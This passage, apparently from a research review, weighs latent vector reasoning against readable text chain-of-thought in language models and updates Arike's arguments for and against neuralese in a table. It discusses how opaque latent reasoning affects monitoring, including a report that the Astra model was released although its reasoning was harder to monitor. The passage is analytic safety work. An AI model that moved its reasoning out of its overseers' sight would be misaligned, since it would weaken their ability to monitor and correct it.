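Zou, Xiong and Liu attribute Coconut's low GSM8K score to error accumulation. But CODI also feeds back six hidden states on GPT-2 and almost matches short CoT, so over six steps the training method seems to matter more than accumulated error. Replacing HybridAgent's vectors with the nearest words, which should remove small errors, made it slightly less accurate. Nobody has run a similar test on latent chains of thousands of steps, where the formula predicts the most accumulated error.

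Sampling also makes each attempt different, which helps with reinforcement learning, majority votes and repeated tries. Adding noise can do the same for vectors, as it did for soft tokens. Searching over partial solutions is harder with vectors. With text, a program can sample ten continuations of a partly written solution, have another model score them and keep the best. A commenter on *13 Arguments* also suggests inserting a remark such as "I made a mistake" into a trace, letting the model continue, and training on the edited version if the answer improves, but there is no obvious way to add that remark to a chain of vectors.

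One disadvantage of tokens is that each discards most of the hidden state that produced it, though the cache makes this loss smaller than it looks. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that ordinary models already do much of their reasoning in hidden states and that the text is only a partial record. If this is right, it is a reason to study hidden states, but it also means that a model can write its steps and still benefit from latent computation, as Cai and colleagues' feedback model did.

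### Arike's arguments after 2026

*13 Arguments* (Rauno Arike, 2025) collects six arguments for a move to neuralese and seven against. It counts a model as using neuralese if the model can perform more than 10,000 serial operations without passing through readable text.

| Argument | Supports | Effect of later evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text loses information | Neuralese | Mixed: carrying a vector helps, but often only a little |
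| Later training is taking a larger share of compute | Neuralese | Stronger, though on thin data |
| Many researchers are working on recurrent models | Neuralese | Stronger |
| Some people seem to think without words | Neuralese | Unchanged |
| Training should favour reasoning inside the weights over reasoning in tokens | Neuralese | Weaker: latent steps trained only on answers failed on GPT-2 |
| A model with hidden recurrence can do everything CoT can, and more | Neuralese | Unchanged |
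| Text supplies worked reasoning | Text | Stronger, though distillation helps |
| Recurrence prevents parallel training | Text | Weaker: approximations work at a few billion parameters |
| Readable reasoning has business value | Text | Little changed |
| People rely on language, perhaps because separate words limit errors | Text | Mixed: theory supports it, but experiments so far don't |
| Nobody has made neuralese work at scale | Text | Slightly weaker |
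| Deeper models take longer to process each batch | Text | Weaker for two loops, not for long chains |
| Readable reasoning helps with safety | Text | Mixed |

Arike's claim that hidden recurrence can only add power is about a model that can still write tokens when that works better, so Xu and Sato's result on counting doesn't refute it.

Nanbeige4.2 and, if the reports are right, Astra complicate the argument from past failures. They show that recurrence works at scale, but both perform far fewer than 10,000 operations before each word. HybridAgent comes closer to meeting Arike's definition. Its 14-billion-parameter version has 40 layers, or about 200 operations per step, so a latent passage of more than 50 steps would exceed 10,000 operations. However, its vectors stay close to ordinary words, and it is much smaller than a frontier model.

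On safety, Arike doubted that companies would keep readable reasoning for long if neuralese turned out to be much more capable, but this hasn't been tested yet. OpenAI reportedly limited Astra's looping to keep its reasoning readable, but it released the model after finding that its reasoning was harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* supports a proposal that companies disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow.

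Arike was unsure whether early transformative AI would reason mainly in text, but thought it somewhat more likely than the 47% chance a prediction market gave at the time. The evidence from 2026 gives little reason to change this estimate much, because the looped models that have reached full scale still do their long reasoning in text.
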